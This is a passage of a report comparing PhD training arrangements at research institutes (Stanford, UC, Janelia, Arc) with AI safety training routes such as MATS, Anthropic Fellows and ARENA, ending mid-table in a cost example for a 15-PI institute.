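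A Stanford research assistant with a 50% appointment also receives full tuition. According to Stanford University, the cost is split between university funds and whatever source pays the student's salary, so an institute that funds a research assistant should expect to pay some of the tuition. Stanford covers the whole student health insurance premium if the student's appointments total at least 25%, and half of it if they total between 10% and 25%.

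Students on fellowships don't get these benefits from the contract. But Stanford Biosciences includes tuition and insurance in its offer of admission, so its students may notice little difference from month to month, though the difference matters more when something goes wrong.

The University of California (UC), which includes Berkeley and UCSF, has a contract with the United Auto Workers that runs from March 20, 2026, to the end of 2029. The lowest salary for graduate student researchers rises by 6% a year, and most higher salaries rise by an average of 3% to 4%, according to a letter from UC's provost (University of California, 2026). Student researchers with children can claim up to $1,900 a quarter for childcare. The provost conceded that PIs would find the raises hard to absorb, though an Arc lab with a guaranteed budget would have less difficulty.

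### When a student counts as an employee

Stanford's union contract covers research assistants, but it covers students on fellowships only if they teach. Two Stanford students could therefore do similar work in the same Arc lab while the union represents only one of them. Arc's grants to Stanford for "University Fellowships" suggest that some of its students may not be represented.

Working in Palo Alto instead of on campus does not by itself take a student out of the union. Stanford must name the main work location in each research assistant's appointment letter, and the union contract allows for sites other than Stanford's. But the contract covers students who provide research services "for the University", and Stanford and the union could disagree about whether that includes research in Arc's building with Arc's money.

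The question of who counts as an employee is much older at the University of California (UC). Before *Association of Graduate Student Employees v. Public Employment Relations Bd* (1992) reached a California court, the state's labor board had decided that graduate researchers at Berkeley were not employees. In December 2021, UC agreed to recognize a union for them. UC now employs about 13,256 graduate researchers, according to its *Graduate Student Researchers*.

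The harder cases were students on fellowships and training grants. Student Researchers United (2021), the group that organized the union, told the labor board that the same person could be a researcher one quarter and a fellow the next "while doing the exact same work". The University of California accepted part of this argument. Its *Article 1 Recognition* counts fellows as employees if their funding requires them to perform a service for the university and they do research under its control, but excludes students whose funding requires little or no service.

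From 2023 the union filed complaints across UC on behalf of science and engineering students whom it thought the university had wrongly left out. Some were on fellowships, and others were first-year students doing rotations. In early 2025, 27 students testified before an arbitrator. The two sides settled before the arbitrator ruled. Simmons and Kim (2025), in *Letter from Provost Newman Regarding GSR Recognition Settlement*, passed on the terms to faculty at UC San Diego:

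- From early 2026, every first-year PhD student assigned to a science or engineering lab gets a 25% appointment as a researcher. The rotation itself remains academic, and the union has no say in it. UC can cut the student's other support by the amount of the wages, so total income need not rise.
- UC had until July 2026 to review students on a fixed list of fellowships and training grants. A student becomes an employee if he or she performs a paid service under UC's direction, has a formal obligation to a PI's sponsored project, and that obligation is related to the fellowship research.
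- A student can't become an employee if the funder's terms forbid it.

UAW 4811's *Tentative Agreement Summary* says that every fellow in these fields who performs a service for UC will get an appointment as a researcher. The provost's version is narrower, and an institute should plan around the detailed conditions.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether these terms cover a UCSF student at Arc. UC's basic definition of a student researcher refers to money "generated by the University" and research under its control. A Core Investigator is a UC professor, but the money and the building are Arc's, and a lab with a guaranteed budget may have no sponsored project. It would be simpler for the institute and the university to agree in writing who employs each student before the student arrives.

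Even full union membership would not protect a student's place in the degree program. The 2026 UC contract leaves admissions, exams, academic progress and the thesis entirely to the university, and Stanford's contract does much the same.

### Inventions and complaints

Stanford's graduate workers have the same rights and duties over inventions as its faculty and staff, and all must sign its patent and copyright agreement. A student in an institute's lab may also use the institute's money, equipment and unpublished methods, which gives the institute a claim too. The affiliation agreement must settle how Stanford and the institute share a patent. A student who hopes to start a company should ask to see those terms before choosing the lab, because the union can't take a dispute over inventions to arbitration.

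A Stanford research assistant with an abusive supervisor can complain to the dean's office or the unit where the assistant works. The union can also file a grievance, but Stanford can put it on hold for four to six months while the university does its own review. If the case reaches arbitration, the arbitrator can order support for the student but can't discipline the supervisor or change any academic decision.

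Joint appointments help when a student reports misconduct, because the university can investigate and punish its own professors as it would on campus. It has much less power over an institute's staff scientist, or over a Janelia group leader with no post at Johns Hopkins. Only the institute can discipline these scientists, and the student may have to complain twice, under two sets of rules.

### International students who work off campus

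Most foreign PhD students in the United States hold an F-1 visa, which ties them to the university that enrolled them. They can work on campus for up to 20 hours a week during the term. Federal immigration regulations (8 CFR 214.2(f)) treat some off-campus sites as part of the campus. The site must be educationally affiliated with the university, through its curriculum or through contractually funded research at the graduate level, and the work must be an integral part of the student's program.

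A standing affiliation agreement makes that easier to show. Without one, a student who takes a salary from an institute will probably need curricular practical training (CPT), a permit for off-campus work that is part of the course of study. A student who uses 12 months of full-time CPT loses the right to optional practical training (OPT), which lets graduates work in the United States for a year, or three years in science and engineering. Someone who spent four years in an institute's lab on full-time CPT would therefore need another visa immediately after graduation.

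An institute can often avoid this by sending the money to the university, which then pays the student as a research assistant or fellow. The university's international office has to approve the arrangement, so the institute should consult it before making an offer.

Stanford promises in its contract not to deny CPT or OPT arbitrarily to students who qualify. It gives each new international PhD student $1,200 toward visa costs, and graduate workers can take up to five paid days a year for immigration proceedings. If visa problems keep a student abroad, Stanford will try to arrange remote work for up to 30 days, though this doesn't help students whose work has to be done in the lab, such as feeding cells.

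UC allows up to three weeks a year of immigration leave. The union calls it paid leave, while the provost calls it unpaid leave during which students can use other paid time off. Students with little paid time off left could therefore lose income.

### When a PI's term ends in a student's third year

A Stanford genetics student working at Arc may be in the third year of the PhD, with the qualifying exam passed, when Arc decides not to renew their PI's term as a Core Investigator. What happens to the student then depends mostly on whether the PI stays at Stanford.

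| | The PI keeps the Stanford post | The PI leaves Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The PI, if he or she can win grants; otherwise Stanford, through the fifth year | Stanford, through the fifth year, or a new PI |
| Who supervises | The same PI | A new principal advisor, with the old PI as co-advisor at most |
| Where the student works | Probably a lab on campus | The new advisor's lab, at Stanford or at Arc |

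The student's main protection is a promise of funding. Stanford's provost, Martinez (2024), confirmed to the union that PhD students in good standing get 12 months of funding a year for up to the first five years. A student who can't get this funding goes to the program's director of graduate studies and then to the dean's office. If the problem isn't academic, the student can bring a union representative to later meetings. Stanford must hold those meetings within 15 days of a request.

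Five years may not be enough to finish. Genetics students spend about four years on research after the qualifying exam, so many need a sixth year. Moving a lab could easily add several more months. The commitment is also a published university policy rather than part of the union contract, so the union probably couldn't take a broken promise to arbitration.

Research assistants have a second, much shorter protection. If Stanford changes a student's supervisor after the student accepts an appointment, the appointment counts as canceled under the contract. Stanford must then try to find a comparable one, and if it can't, it pays the student until the original appointment would have ended. Appointments can be as short as one quarter, so this protection may last only a few weeks.

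A UCSF student at Arc would have less to rely on. UC's Transitional Position Program gives student employees a quarter or semester of funding when they lose a PI. According to UAW 4811's *Transitional Position Program*, applicants must have worked with the PI for at least three quarters or two semesters and must show that either the relationship has broken down beyond repair or the PI has left the university.

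If a PI loses an Arc term but remains a UCSF professor, the PI has not left the university, so the student would lose the lab and its money without meeting either condition. Students whom UC doesn't count as employees may not be able to apply.

The program is also small. UCSF can use it to support up to ten students a year but can spend only $50,000. At UCSF's 2024–25 stipend, that would pay about four students for one quarter each. The pilot version allowed arbitration only if the university left money unspent despite having enough eligible applicants (University of California, 2025), so a student could not have used arbitration to appeal a rejection.

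At Janelia, a Hopkins student in the same position could turn to the second mentor in Baltimore, who already knows the work. But unless another Janelia group leader has room, the student would have to move back to Baltimore and might lose access to the microscopes the project needs.

An institute could remove most of this risk by promising in the affiliation agreement to support every student until graduation, even if it closes the student's lab. Three more years of Stanford's stipend would cost about $175,000, plus tuition and insurance, which is modest for an institute that funds labs of up to 18 people. A promise of lab space is harder to keep, because another PI has to be willing to supervise the work.

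### Federal cuts and smaller PhD classes

Cuts in federal research funding can affect even institutes with their own money, because their partner universities decide how many students to admit. A university that admits a PhD student commits to five years or more of support, and PIs usually pay for most of it from grants. When those grants look uncertain, the safest response is to admit fewer students.

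In February 2025 NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead payments for its grants, far below the rates most research universities had negotiated. The Department of Energy announced a similar cap. By May, courts had temporarily blocked both, according to UC Academic Senate's *Academic Council Minutes of Meeting* (2025). A year later UC's provost was looking for research partners in Europe because she expected federal funding to fall, according to UC Academic Senate's *Academic Council Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Faculty leaders were also discussing how to soften the cost of the new union contract. Higher pay and less grant money both reduce the number of students a PI can afford.

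Some universities have sharply cut PhD places. The Harvard Crimson reported in October 2025 that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would reduce its science PhD places by more than 75% for two years.

The small classes that Johns Hopkins's neuroscience program has recently admitted affect Janelia more directly. If Hopkins kept admitting six students a year, as it did in 2026, the program would eventually shrink from 118 students to about 35. If a tenth of each class chose Janelia, Janelia would get a new neuroscience student less than once a year. Hopkins has not publicly tied the small classes to federal cuts, but the timing is consistent with that.

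The same cuts could help institutes recruit from the students who remain. A campus PI who may lose a grant next year can't safely promise four years of support, while an Arc or Janelia lab usually can.

An institute could also offer to pay for extra places. At Hopkins's stipend of $52,000 a year, a PhD of average length costs about $307,000 before tuition and insurance. The offer would remove the objection that nobody can pay for more students, but the university might still refuse because it would be responsible for the student if the institute changed its plans.

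### What the placement figures show

The best-known figure on careers comes from the same undated flyer as Janelia's visa figures. Janelia reported that 41% of its postdocs had gone on to "faculty and group leader positions". The flyer does not give the years covered or the number of postdocs counted. It also does not specify whether the figure includes group leaders at Janelia itself, or whether the faculty posts were all tenure-track.

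These details could change the figure a lot. Suppose Janelia had employed 300 postdocs by 2019, and 95 were still there. If the 41% refers only to those who had left, 84 people had become faculty or group leaders. If it refers to all 300, the number was 123, or 60% of those who had left. The rate also depends on how long ago people left, because some scientists take several years to get a faculty job.

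A national comparison is only a rough guide. A working group advising NIH's director reported in 2012 that about 26% of people with biomedical PhDs were in tenured or tenure-track posts, down from about 34% in 1993. Janelia's rate looks much better, but the national figure includes many people who never did a postdoc or never wanted to be professors, and it leaves out group leaders at research institutes. A fairer comparison would be with postdocs in similar fields at places like Stanford or Harvard during the same years.

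Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show that Janelia trains people better, because Janelia and Arc are well known, pay well and can choose among strong applicants. If the postdocs Janelia picked would have had a 40% chance of a faculty job if they had trained elsewhere, then a rate of 41% would mean that Janelia had added almost nothing to their chances.

### Studies that isolate the effect of training

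To separate the effect of training from that of selection, researchers need to compare people who were equally promising at the start. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this with applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. NIH scored the applications and funded those above a cutoff, so applicants just above and just below it were much alike. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they estimated that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%.

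The benefit is modest. It matters for Janelia because HHMI doesn't let its postdocs take NIH fellowships. They probably don't lose all of the benefit, since HHMI pays them and their labs are well funded. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige or independence that came with it.

Fabian Waldinger studied how professors affect PhD students by looking at the Nazi government's expulsion of Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Some mathematics departments, such as Göttingen's, lost many of their best professors, while others lost none. The government did not choose whom to expel by how well their students were doing, so Waldinger could estimate the professors' effect by comparing how students fared in the two kinds of departments before and after the expulsions.

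The differences were large. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that raising a department's faculty quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ, made its PhD students:

- 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal;
- 10 percentage points more likely to become a full professor;
- 16 percentage points more likely to have their work cited at all.

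This is the best evidence that an institute with outstanding PIs could improve its students' careers, rather than just attract students who would have done well anyway. But mathematicians in the 1930s didn't need labs, and the study measured the quality of a whole department. A Janelia student has one main supervisor, takes courses from Hopkins professors and may be the only student in the lab. It is hard to know which of these people matter most.

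Established scientists seem to depend less than students on the people around them. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany became less productive when their departments lost good colleagues. So an institute that gathers excellent scientists may do more for its students than for its PIs.

No published study seems to compare PhD students trained at standalone institutes with equally strong students trained at universities. There also seem to be no public figures on how many students at Janelia or Arc leave without a degree, how long the rest take to graduate, or how many have to change labs because a PI's term ends. Janelia could report what its 28 PhD graduates are doing now, but that group is too small to support firm conclusions. If 41% of them had become faculty, the margin of error from chance alone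 would be about 18 percentage points either way.

A larger institute could get a much better idea of what its training adds by following the applicants it nearly accepted as well as those it took, and comparing the two groups after ten years or so. EMBL, for example, has so many applicants for each place that it must turn away many who are almost indistinguishable from those it admits.

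## How AI safety researchers are trained now

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Much of this research happens at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest takes place at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical workers, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

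Newcomers usually enter the field through a mentored fellowship, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence. Fellows don't earn a degree, so a nonprofit or company can host them without a university's help.

### How MATS chooses and places fellows

The largest well-documented program is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It recruits fellows and places them with mentors, most of whom work at other organizations. The summer 2026 cohort was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. MATS also ran winter and autumn cohorts that year. It trained more than 630 researchers between its first program, in the winter of 2021–22, and August 2026.

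About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 (between 5% and 6%) got offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application records. The PhD programs at EMBL and in neuroscience at Johns Hopkins are more selective.

MATS now selects fellows in three stages:

1. Applicants describe their background, write short answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two references. They choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy.
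2. Those on the empirical track take one or two tests of research judgment and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants on every track who get through then apply to "streams", each of which has its own research agenda and one or more mentors.
3. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

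In summer 2026, an AI model did much of the early screening and scoring of MATS applications. MATS bars applicants from using AI to write their answers, except on tests where this is allowed.

The selection process is not very good at predicting who will do well. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three cohorts, a standardized coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. All the information in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rate only people who got in, so these figures don't show how well the process filters out weak applicants. But they suggest that mentors learn a lot by working with someone that they couldn't learn from an application.

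PhD students and their supervisors learn these things during rotations. Most MATS fellows don't have rotations, but the stream led by Anthropic researchers has a short version. Mentors present project ideas at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.

### Pay, computing and the extension

The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows in summer 2026 got a stipend of $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000, according to MATS. Computing is the main equipment cost in much of this research because fellows need processors to train and run models.

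MATS has since raised both amounts. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. The stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, slightly more than Janelia pays a first-year postdoc. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows don't need a PhD.

At MATS, a mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

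After the main program, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. MATS says it decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. About 75% of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. A fellow who gets the full extension therefore does about 15 months of supervised research, which is still far shorter than a PhD.

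MATS can provide J-1 exchange visas because it runs an educational program, but it is not part of UC Berkeley and tells fellows not to expect student cards.

### A placement at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (unrelated to Arc Institute) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. It studies, for example, how to estimate a simple network's average output by analyzing the network's structure. Fellows might design an algorithm for this or find a case where someone else's algorithm fails. Most projects are theoretical, though some fellows write code to test an idea.

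Fellows work in the organization's Berkeley office. Each meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two to three hours is not unusual, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center* page. Fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning what those researchers do. They choose projects with their mentors, and most fellows work on several during their stay.

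Applicants to the Alignment Research Center's fellowship need the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. The center also wants people who might join it full-time by September 2027, so it uses the fellowship partly to evaluate potential hires.

MATS and the Alignment Research Center split the work of hosting a fellow much as NIH and a university do. MATS finds and screens the fellow, pays the stipend and arranges housing and a visa, while the Alignment Research Center provides a desk, a research problem and a mentor. A small nonprofit can therefore take fellows without an admissions office. But the fellow has no thesis committee, and if the mentor is a poor match, the fellow turns mainly to a MATS research manager.

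### Anthropic's fellowship and the ARENA course

AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic started its program in December 2024 with funding for 10 to 15 people (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows had taken part by fall 2026. Fellows work for four months on projects that Anthropic researchers propose, with the goal of producing a paper or other public result.

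Anthropic pays fellows about $65,000 over the four months, much more than MATS does. Anthropic said it couldn't sponsor visas for fellows in its 2026 cohorts, so it expected them to have their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows can work in shared offices in Berkeley or London. Constellation, a nonprofit that runs the Berkeley workspace, handles applications and interviews.

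The fellowship now also covers work outside safety. Rumage lists five areas, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), so some of the program's graduates may never have worked on safety.

OpenAI has a similar program, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and also offers workspace at Constellation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

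ARENA teaches technical skills in a five-week course in London. The first week, which is optional, covers neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, and methods for testing models, followed by a week on a project of their own. They write code in pairs, with help from teaching assistants.

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its course in June 2026. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of their own skill rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing models. They estimated that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone. These figures are self-assessments, and ARENA did not report testing the participants' skills before and after the course.

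| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows | ARENA, May–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 12 weeks, then usually 6–12 months more | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| Selection | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants | Not published | 30 or 35 offers from 571 applicants |
| Support | $15,000, housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week | Housing |
| Computing | $12,000 | About $15,000 a month | Shared, for exercises |
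| Main product | A research project | A paper or other public result | Technical skills |

(ARENA's report gives both figures for the number of offers.)

A course like ARENA's needs teachers but no research mentors, so it can grow without taking up senior researchers' time. It can also prepare people for a fellowship. It is less useful for judging whether someone can do independent research, because most of the exercises have known answers.

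### What alumni go on to do

Most of the available figures suggest that around three quarters or more of fellows stay in AI safety. They come from different groups of people and are less solid than they look:

| Who counted | When | Sample | Response rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | Early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni of its first four programs | 46% | 78% doing alignment research |
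| MATS | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni | Not given | Most at AI safety organizations |
| MATS | Late 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | Not given | 75% in AI alignment, transparency or security |
| Christopher Clay | Probably summer 2025 | 647 people from nine fellowships | None; used LinkedIn profiles | About 80% in AI safety |

The 2024 survey is the easiest to check because MATS reported the sample and the response rate. The 78% of respondents working on alignment includes 29% who were doing independent research. Only one respondent was working to make AI more capable. But about 85 alumni did not reply, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably nearer the top of that range, though people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

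The 2025 survey has the same problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyzes the survey, warns that it favors successful alumni who are still in touch with MATS. The analysis also gives conflicting figures for the share of respondents in recent cohorts who worked at AI safety organizations. Its table shows 83% to 100% for each cohort, while its text gives 50 to 80% or more.

In the same survey, alumni most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). So alumni value the fellowship about as much for helping them prove themselves to employers as for what they learned.

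*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Clay, is the only one of the four counts from outside MATS. Clay looked up people who had listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, including 218 from MATS. Clay did not formally define AI safety work and called the 80% figure a rough indication. The sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, and 11% had gone on to another fellowship.

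Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time and that over 65% had published work from the fellowship. In early 2026, it had reported papers from over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts. The newer figure may be lower only because recent fellows haven't had time to publish.

Of the 26 people who finished the ARENA course, six had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. ARENA is unusually frank about this in its report, which shows how easily counting jobs can overstate a program's effect.

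None of these figures shows how many fellows would have worked in AI safety anyway. MATS could estimate this better by comparing the fellows it accepted for summer 2026 with the 63 or so applicants on its waiting list, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

### PhD students and university posts

Students can also do a PhD on AI safety at a university, usually by joining an ordinary program and finding a professor who works on the subject. Alistair Letcher, for example, is a PhD student at Oxford under Jakob Foerster and works on making AI agents more robust and easier to interpret, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. A few universities have dedicated programs. The University of York offers a funded doctorate in safe AI that involves outside partners and prepares students for jobs in industry, regulation and research,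 according to its *Safe AI PhD* page.

Outside fellowships pay for some of these students. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact with one another and with people, offers up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years. Fellows must be enrolled at an accredited university, and the fellowship does not cover tuition, according to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*. An American PhD student would need other funding for at least two years.

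The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has offered a longer fellowship that funds five years of a PhD. It covers tuition, fees and an annual stipend of up to $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The maximum stipend is about $18,000 less than Stanford's biosciences students get. The institute did not take applications in fall 2026 for students starting in 2027, while it reconsidered the program.

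Both fellowships support students wherever they study, but neither creates places for PhD students at a safety nonprofit. A student could presumably still visit one or take a break from the PhD to do a fellowship.

Some people connect universities with AI safety organizations. Yoshua Bengio founded the safety nonprofit LawZero and has long been a professor at the Université de Montréal. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's Autumn 2026 program leads a research group and expects the fellow to work closely with a postdoc or PhD student in that group. But these ties depend on individuals. None of the biographies of the Alignment Research Center's five mentors lists a current faculty post, so at a university with rules like Stanford's, these mentors could only co-advise PhD students.

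As of December 2026, no standalone AI safety organization seems to have a formal joint PhD program like Janelia's or joint professorships like Arc Institute's. Informal co-supervision is harder to rule out, because a student and two advisors can arrange it without announcing it. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago awards its own PhDs and has some funding for AI safety research, but it is a computer science school.

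None of the nonprofits has explained why it has no such programs. A PhD student needs about five years of supervision, and most of the nonprofits are young, small, and may not know what they will be working on in two years. They also need a university less than Janelia does, because they can recruit people through MATS who are not enrolled in a degree program.

MATS has begun to offer longer posts that compete with academic ones. MATS says its new residency will last 6 to 24 months and take up to 30 people a year, with the first group starting in early 2027. One version is a two-year staff job for people who want to develop their own research instead of doing a PhD or postdoc. Another is partly for recent PhDs who want an alternative to a postdoc. Both are for people with a record of serious research, so neither replaces the first few years of PhD training.

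### Where people are scarce

Safety organizations have plenty of applicants and too few people to supervise them. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that even organizations with money to hire often couldn't take on juniors. A senior researcher can guide only a few people well, so these organizations hire people who need little guidance.

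They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This helps explain why a few months with a well-known mentor can be so valuable. It also means that a new PhD whose supervisor is unknown in AI safety may have trouble getting noticed, even after years of good work.

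Eight AI safety organizations were advertising a total of 69 jobs on June 17, 2026, according to *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026). Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes jobs that weren't publicly advertised and jobs at the large AI companies.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. The number of new job seekers will be smaller, because some fellows already work in AI safety, others return to a PhD, and Clay found that about a fifth did more than one fellowship. Still, there are so many fellows relative to the size of the field that many capable people will probably fail to find safety jobs.

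The shortage of mentors is less severe for short fellowships than for long-term jobs. MATS found 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. Many senior researchers can apparently spare an hour or two a week for a few months, especially if a research manager does some of the work. Employing a junior researcher is a bigger commitment, because the supervisor has to find useful work for them year after year.

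*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are especially hard to find. They keep projects moving and help researchers develop, but don't have to be great researchers. The review also found shortages of senior operations staff and grantmakers, though it relied partly on interviews and unpublished data. Its conclusions about mentors draw on Teichman's interviews, so the two sources are not independent. MATS also has an interest in showing that the field needs better training.

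At the large AI companies, engineers need years of software experience to put a safety method into a product, and the companies usually fill those jobs from their own staff. A fellowship prepares people poorly for this work because outsiders can't practice on the companies' systems. Security specialists are also in demand. According to the same review, nearly half of the AI company jobs listed by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, required information security skills.

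Employers still see value in training programs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people who run safety organizations. Several of the 38 recommended the same few programs when asked how newcomers should build their skills.

Organizations disagree about what holds them back and how to fix it. Some larger ones told Teichman they had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more positions. Some employers thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so they could test four or five times as many people, even if those people produced little research.

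In late 2025, technical organizations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. But most of Teichman's interviewees thought that people who come up with new approaches would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than beginners because they could recognize bad code.

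If organizations respond by hiring even fewer junior researchers, the shortage of supervisors could get worse. Today's senior researchers developed their judgment over years of doing research, and junior researchers need someone to give them the time and guidance to do the same.

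## How a standalone AI safety institute could train researchers

A new AI safety institute that wants to train people has five main options: joint appointments, a joint PhD program, postdocs only, mentored fellowships, or its own degree. At least three safety institutes launched in 2026, and none seems to have arranged a way to take PhD students. Holding off makes sense if AI will do most research within a few years, but it could hurt the field if experienced human researchers are still needed in the 2030s.

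### What the new institutes plan

Resolution, a nonprofit that will have its main office in Berkeley, brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the safety group Timaeus. It works on theory that could justify confidence in an AI system before anyone builds it. It hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders concede that this could hurt junior researchers' opportunities, and that hiring experienced people may worsen the shortage of them. They have asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own agendas.

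The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is more open to students. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to do so. An early job advertisement, *Founding Operations Lead*, appeared under the name Institute for Responsible Superintelligence Studies, apparently a previous name for RESI. It describes a place for faculty, graduate students and postdocs from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and other Boston-area universities, with temporary space by September 2026.

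RESI plans to have regular visitors and working groups whose leaders decide how to run them. Students could presumably join a group while staying enrolled and supervised at their own university. This would require much less paperwork than a joint PhD program, but RESI would have no students of its own.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) plans to start its first full research semester in the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2027. Its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI has no affiliation with a larger institution but will hold learning seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a mathematics department does. Tsimerman wants to teach people the existing theory quickly. This sounds more like retraining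 for people who can already do research than a replacement for a PhD.

### Five options compared

| Option | First trained researcher | Who controls research and publication | What the trainee leaves with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint appointments | About five years after the first new student enrolls | The PI chooses projects; the university sets thesis rules | A PhD from a known university |
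| Joint PhD program | The same, plus time to negotiate with a partner | The institute and its partner | A PhD from a known university |
| Postdocs only | Two or three years | The institute | Research and references to add to an existing PhD |
| Mentored fellowships | About three months | The institute and the mentor | A project, a reference and contacts |
| Own degree | Five to ten years after the announcement | The institute, within the accreditor's rules | A PhD from an unfamiliar school |

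Joint appointments probably give PIs the best supply of PhD students, but a department has to approve each PI separately. With a joint PhD program, the institute negotiates once and its PIs don't need faculty posts. However, the partner university can cut admissions, as Johns Hopkins seems to have done.

An institute can hire postdocs almost immediately, and they need less guidance than students, which suits a field where senior researchers have little time to supervise. But someone else has to train them first, so hiring postdocs adds little if universities produce too few PhDs with the right skills.

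Mentored fellowships are the quickest form of training to start, especially if MATS finds and pays the fellows. A PI commits to a fellow for about three months and can then offer a longer post, already knowing the fellow's work.

An institute would have the most control over its PhD students if it granted its own degrees, but with 15 PIs it would be near the minimum size for running a school, judging by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

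Computing matters under every option. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started and then quit an AI safety PhD in Germany, describes regularly thinking of experiments but not running them because the necessary computing seemed out of reach. An institute with money can provide computing for its students. Universities may also get help from donors. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that the chipmaker would give $50 million of computing a year for five years, with Imperial College London among the beneficiaries.

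Access to the newest AI models is harder to buy. Resolution predicts that companies will keep some models restricted for long periods and share them only with organizations that have strong security. An institute could most easily clear staff and postdocs who work full-time in its offices. PhD students who share code with a campus group would be harder to include, and fellows might spend much of a three-month stay waiting for permission.

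### A worked example with 15 PIs

Suppose an institute has 15 PIs and fills every place it offers. The example makes these assumptions:

- A PhD takes five years, and nobody drops out. The institute has either Janelia's 2019 ratio of students to labs or three students per PI, about the same as EMBL.
- Each PI has two postdocs, who stay for three years. Janelia had slightly more than two per lab in 2019.
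- Each PI takes two fellows at a time, twice a year, for three months.
- Students earn Stanford's 2026–27 biosciences stipend of $58,460, postdocs earn Arc Institute's minimum of $80,000, and fellows earn the $6,400 a month that MATS offers from January 2027.
- Pay stays flat, and the institute covers all of it. The figures leave out tuition, insurance, housing, computing and supervisors' salaries.

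| | Trainees at one time | Finish each year | First finish after | Pay per person trained | Total pay per year |
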